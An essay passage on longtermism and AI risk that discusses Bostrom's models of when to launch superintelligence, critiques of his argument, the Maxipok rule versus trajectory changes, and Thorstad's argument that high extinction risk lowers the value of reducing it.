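Shulman and Thornley mention that very cautious regulation might deprive people of new cures, which would be one burden of a strong longtermist policy. With advanced AI, that burden could be enormous. MacAskill warned in 2022 that people who care only about the present might want to rush AI development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how far that reasoning supports rushing.

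Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and disease. Everyone would then face the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

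The result depends on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. That is still far more risk than most people would call acceptable. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

Jones (2025) found a similar pattern when he asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for economic growth of 10% a year. Someone who values extra income highly even when already rich would accept a 33% risk, but someone more cautious would accept 2% at most. If AI also halved death rates, even the cautious person would accept about 25%, because someone who already lives comfortably can gain more from a longer life than from more wealth.

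Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They find that a planner with realistic risk aversion, weighing faster growth against extinction, would pay a great deal to reduce the danger and might give up the technology altogether if some risk remained. But their paper is mainly about growth, and their planner acts for humankind over the long run, so their result doesn't refute Bostrom's.

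### How long to wait

Superintelligence could be launched after a delay, rather than now or never. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but some people die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weighs these two effects in its simplest timing model to calculate the delay that gives people alive today the most expected years of life.

| Chance that an immediate launch kills everyone | Best wait if safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
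|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If a risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But in the model, people have 40 years left on average, so 2.5% of them die each year, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life. Averaged over everyone, that loss is also about two percentage points, so a long wait gains nothing.

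The model's death rate is too high for short waits. It is about three times the actual rate of roughly 0.8% a year, because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today will die decades from now. At 0.8%, the same formula gives a best wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The right answer is somewhere in between, because death rates rise as today's population ages.

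Bostrom's more elaborate models can favour an earlier or a later launch. If people discount their own future at 3% a year, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies a wait of 29 years instead of none. If life after the launch is twice as good, the best wait drops back to none. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. A treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence would favour a later one.

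The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

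In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at a steady size, it loses only about a millionth of its future to a one-year delay, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 10,000 years. For people alive today, the same cut is worth a delay of about five months at the death rate in Bostrom's model, or 15 months at the actual rate.

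### Objections to Bostrom's argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks developers should get a solid majority of the world's population to agree before taking a risk like this. He also doubts that the models measure what people want. Most people would probably reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and many also care about what happens after their own deaths. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but argues that it roughly cancels out, since the old want more time for their grandchildren and the young want their grandparents to live.

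Another critic starts from a footnote where Bostrom says the risk can also mean the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that bargain monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants.

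Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how benefits are shared and the possibility that extra centuries matter less to people than the next few decades. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to progress, and that many people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These replies are fair, but they rely on moral considerations that a count of expected years does not include. Someone who cares only about people alive today can still reject the gamble, either by giving weight to consent or by refusing to risk everyone's life for a small chance of a large benefit.

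In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he would not endorse counting only people alive today, all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. The paper says that its analysis does not support any particular policy, and it lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for arguing for haste, and Bostrom accepted that people might well quote the paper carelessly.

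Even a little concern for future people lengthens the wait. A reader reran the simplest model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. People alive today would still have a life expectancy of about 1,000 years.

Nanda has since agreed that long pauses look much worse to someone who is not a longtermist. But he pointed out that most work on AI risk, such as safety research and better testing of models, involves much less of a trade-off. Research that makes AI safer but doesn't delay it gives people alive today a better chance of surviving without making them wait longer for the cures.

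## Whether longtermism puts existential risk first

Longtermism can seem to require putting existential risk first. Nick Bostrom made this priority a rule, which he called Maxipok. Under it, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule treats all OK outcomes alike, so a future that achieves 60% of what humanity could have achieved counts for as much as one that achieves 95%. Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, "rather than a principle of absolute validity" (quoted in *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, Effective Altruism Forum, 2025).

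A longtermist can also work on trajectory changes, which are lasting changes in how good the future is if no existential catastrophe occurs. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* treats them as a second way to help future generations, alongside making sure those generations exist. MacAskill judges a change by its significance (how much better or worse the world is while the change lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (how far it depended on particular people's actions, rather than being bound to happen anyway). His main historical example is the abolition of slavery. He argues that economic development did not make abolition inevitable, and that slavery might have stayed legal and widespread for much longer without the campaign that a small group of Quakers helped to start.

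Abolition clearly passes the test of significance, and MacAskill makes a reasonable case for contingency. Persistence is harder to establish, because two centuries is very short compared with a million years. Longtermists interested in trajectory changes therefore look for moments of lock-in, when a distribution of power or a set of values or institutions becomes effectively permanent.

### The two parts of an action's value

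*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that longtermists should reject Maxipok. It compares an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money they control, and splits the difference in expected value into two parts:

Overall impact = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we take the action, and Pb is the same probability under the baseline. Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future in those two cases, given that no catastrophe occurs. The first term is the action's existential impact, the value it adds by changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, the value it adds by changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

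The paper's main example is a choice about world government. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% worse at every future time. The government therefore raises the probability of survival from 0.99 (Pb) to 1 (Px). If the surviving future is worth 1 without the government (Kb), it is worth 0.95 with it (Kx). The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Maxipok still recommends the government, because under that rule only the existential impact counts.

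The numbers are stipulated, and the government would be worth having if the bioterrorism risk were above 5%. But the example still shows that a longtermist who follows Maxipok can make the future worse. The example works because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. A permanent loss of 60% might well count as one, and under Maxipok we should then prevent it, so part of the disagreement is about how large a loss must be to count.

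### Are futures either near-best or near-worthless?

Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name Dichotomy for a strict version of this idea, on which almost all the probability lies near zero value or near some very high value, and nothing we do can move the future anywhere else. If Dichotomy is true, a future that avoids catastrophe is already close to the best possible, and improving it gains hardly anything.

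Bostrom's own defence was that many good civilisations would approach the best path over time. A society decent enough to reach 1% of the possible value would keep improving until it reached, say, 90%. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might work out what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded by them.

A subtler version of this defence holds that as people get richer, they eventually satisfy their selfish wants, so even a weak wish to do good would direct most of a vast fortune. But some selfish wants have no such limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who want to do good can also be wrong about what is good, and might spend the resources of whole star systems on temples to their god.

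Another way to defend Dichotomy is to suppose that value has a ceiling. In one imagined future, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, on an Earth without war or pollution. Few of us would trade this future for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that it is already a good part of the way to the best one. According to the paper, this defence works only if the ceiling is low enough for most surviving futures to come near it, yet high enough that we are not near it already.

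A longtermist could believe the ceiling is that high. The paper's other reply is harder to answer. A ceiling on how good things can get does not imply a limit on how bad they can get, and a hellish future ten times as large does seem about ten times as bad. If so, some futures in which humanity survives are far worse than nothing, and even a tiny chance of them could make extinction preferable to survival, which is a conclusion that maxipok cannot support.

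The remaining defence depends on the assumption that the best use of resources is at least a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so a future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. There is little evidence for or against this. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which hints that peak experiences can be extremely intense. But suppose you could have either ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by ten neutral years. Someone who prefers the first option doesn't seem to believe that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best we know. The paper takes no position on whether the assumption is true.

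Its most convincing objection applies even if that claim is true. Different groups may divide up space, and some may use their share superbly while others waste theirs. The future could then achieve anywhere from almost none to almost all of its possible value, and slightly enlarging the share held by groups with better values would improve it even if doing so prevented no catastrophe.

We should also be unsure whether Dichotomy holds, and averaging a two-peaked range of futures with more spread-out ones gives a range that is no longer two-peaked. The exception is if the best futures are vastly better in the case where Dichotomy is true, because that case then dominates the average. The paper answers that this reasoning would let ever more extreme theories of value determine the decision, however unlikely they are, with no natural place to stop.

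### Do other effects wash out?

Maxipok could also be right if nothing short of existential catastrophe has lasting effects. On this view, dictatorships eventually fall, and the effects of wars and changes in values fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this would support a narrower rule than Maxipok. If every tyranny eventually ends, only preventing the end of civilisation matters much in the long run. Even an AI takeover that killed every human might not count as the end of civilisation, since the AI would continue the one humans began.

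The paper also gives two reasons to think that actions other than reducing existential risk could have lasting effects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike human officials, it could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the originals. Space settlement could also have lasting effects. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack because of the distances between them, so whoever settles a system first might keep it forever.

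Short-lived events could then have permanent effects. A dictator who secures power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and might have AGI before those are over. According to the paper, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. It gives no calculation for this, and nobody has yet seen an institution last as long as it describes. But strong longtermism already relies on such persistence for extinction and AI tyranny, and someone who accepts it in those cases has little reason to rule it out in milder ones.

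### How much room for improvement?

Even if trajectory changes can matter, they may matter less than survival. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares the two. "Surviving" is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the value of the future if we do, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. He illustrates the argument with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, figures he calls close to his own views.

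If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and a surviving future would have 10% of the best feasible value, eliminating the risk would raise expected value by 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it by 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

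Nobody can do either of these things completely, so the ratio is little guide to where the next dollar should go. If the same effort would close an equal fraction of either gap, spending it on flourishing does 36 times as much good. Spending it on survival does more good only if it would close a fraction of the survival gap more than 36 times as large. MacAskill calls doubt about whether we can make progress on flourishing the strongest argument against his view, and he concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value. The 10% is also a philosophical judgement. Someone who thinks the happy, peaceful Earth described above is close to the best possible future could put flourishing at 80%, and with an 80% chance of surviving the two gains would then be equal.

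MacAskill also argues that survival is worth less than it seems, because a world that only just avoids extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated and poorly led. The futures that risk reduction saves may therefore be worse than average, a drawback that improving flourishing doesn't have.

### Which of these changes help people alive today?

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate on whether the next person or dollar does more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving futures in which we survive. According to the announcement, the forum had partly moved away from the word "longtermism" for the reasons Alexander gave when he advised talking about existential risk instead. One reason for the debate was that people who stop discussing longtermism may also stop discussing projects that neither common-sense morality nor the danger of extinction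 would lead them to consider.

The debate was hard to frame. The organisers defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, so a future in which conscious AI systems killed every human and then lived good lives would not count as extinction. One participant objected that preventing an AI takeover might be the best way both to avoid extinction and to improve the future. The forum user jackva later similarly argued that wider support for preventing existential catastrophe would mostly serve both aims.

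People alive today have reason to care about several trajectory changes, whatever they think of the far future. If a small group used advanced AI to seize power, people alive today would be the first to live under its rule, so they have ample reason to prevent it. They also have ample reason to keep powerful countries democratic. In the world government example, the 5% loss starts at once, so someone who counts only present people would have good reason to reject the bargain too. They would accept it only if most of the loss fell on later generations.

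By contrast, the case for working on rules for settling space or legal rights for digital minds now rests largely on concern for the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond Earth, to prevent a premature division that might become permanent. The ban would do almost nothing for anyone alive today, unless a race for territory would otherwise lead to war. Legal rights for digital minds would mostly protect beings that do not exist yet, though the first of them could arrive within our lifetimes.

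In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander wrote that he rarely saw longtermists trying to change a civilisation's values except for the sake of nearer-term effects. Most wanted to influence what happened up to the arrival of transformative AI, which put them "on the same page as thoughtful short-termists". Nanda's argument from the risk of extinction leaves just as little room for trajectory changes. A commenter on Alexander's essay wrote that spreading better values may not matter much if transformative AI is less than 20 years away, unless the AI itself ends up with those values.

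These doubts described the field fairly well in 2022, but they are less convincing as a claim about what longtermists ought to do. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill wrote that much of the future's expected value is lost in cases where developers make AI do what they intend and then use it to lock in poor values. This could happen without anyone dying, and people alive today might be content with the result.

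### When high risk makes survival worth less

The philosopher David Thorstad raises another challenge to the longtermist case in *High risk, low reward*, arguing that a high risk of extinction can make reducing that risk less important. In his simplest model, every existential catastrophe means extinction, each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and the risk *r* is the same in every century. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future has an expected value of only four centuries' worth. The 10¹⁴ future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate amount to 10,000 centuries' worth.

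Suppose we remove a tenth of this century's risk, cutting it from 20% to 18%. That adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving the century. Surviving is worth five centuries in expectation, this one and the four after it, so the gain is 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If the risk had started at 2%, removing a tenth would add only 0.2 points, but surviving would be worth 50 centuries, so the gain would again be a tenth of a century. In general, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* centuries, however high the risk.

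The astronomical value returns if the danger is temporary. Under what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, getting through this century is worth about 801 centuries, so the same two-point gain is worth 16 centuries. The result depends on both how long the dangerous period lasts and how high the risk is afterwards.

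| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Dangerous period lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3 |

*Value of removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk, in centuries of human life at the present level.*

Growth in value from century to century strengthens the case for reducing risk less than one might expect. If each century is better than the last by a fixed amount and the risk is a constant 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. With no growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only slightly more than that.

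Thorstad doubts that risk will fall fast enough. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how wisdom would cut the risk a hundredfold or more. A richer society might spend more on safety, as the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues, yet new technology causes most of the danger, and countries tend to spend too little on safety that benefits everyone. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A hostile superintelligence could probably reach Mars.

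Thorstad sets aside an argument many longtermists would put first, that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by giving someone, or something, the power to manage every other risk. This is a large omission. The AI-enforced institutions in *Beyond Existential Risk* are one way this could happen, so anyone who expects lock-in soon has a reason to expect lower risk afterwards. Thorstad's challenge should be much more troubling to people who think lock-in is unlikely.

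The same challenge applies to trajectory changes. A reform that made every future century 5% better would be worth a fifth of a century if risk stayed at 20% per century, and 32 centuries if risk fell to 0.1% per century after two centuries. In both cases, the reform is worth twice as much as removing a tenth of this century's risk. How long the future lasts therefore does not determine which of the two a longtermist should prefer, provided the reform lasts as long as civilisation does, but it does affect whether either does more good than bednets.

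In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) shows how much this can change a published estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%, the same cost and effect that Lifland assumed for disease. In the most favourable of their three models, this would cost between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. They assumed humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. When Thorstad allowed for a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. It rose again, to between $250 and $1,000, when he assumed the spending would reduce risk only in this century. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

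High risk affects the present-people case quite differently. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% saves 160 million of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation, while cutting it from 2% to 1.8% saves 16 million. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, either cut is worth a tenth of a century, or a billion lives if a century holds 10 billion. So if a given effort removes a fixed share of the risk, a tenfold higher risk makes the present-people case ten times stronger and leaves the longtermist case unchanged. If the effort instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, the higher risk leaves the present-people case unchanged and makes the longtermist case ten times weaker.

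High existential risk today strengthens the longtermist case for reducing it only if the risk later becomes low. For example, with two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries, while cutting a 2% risk by a tenth is worth only about two.
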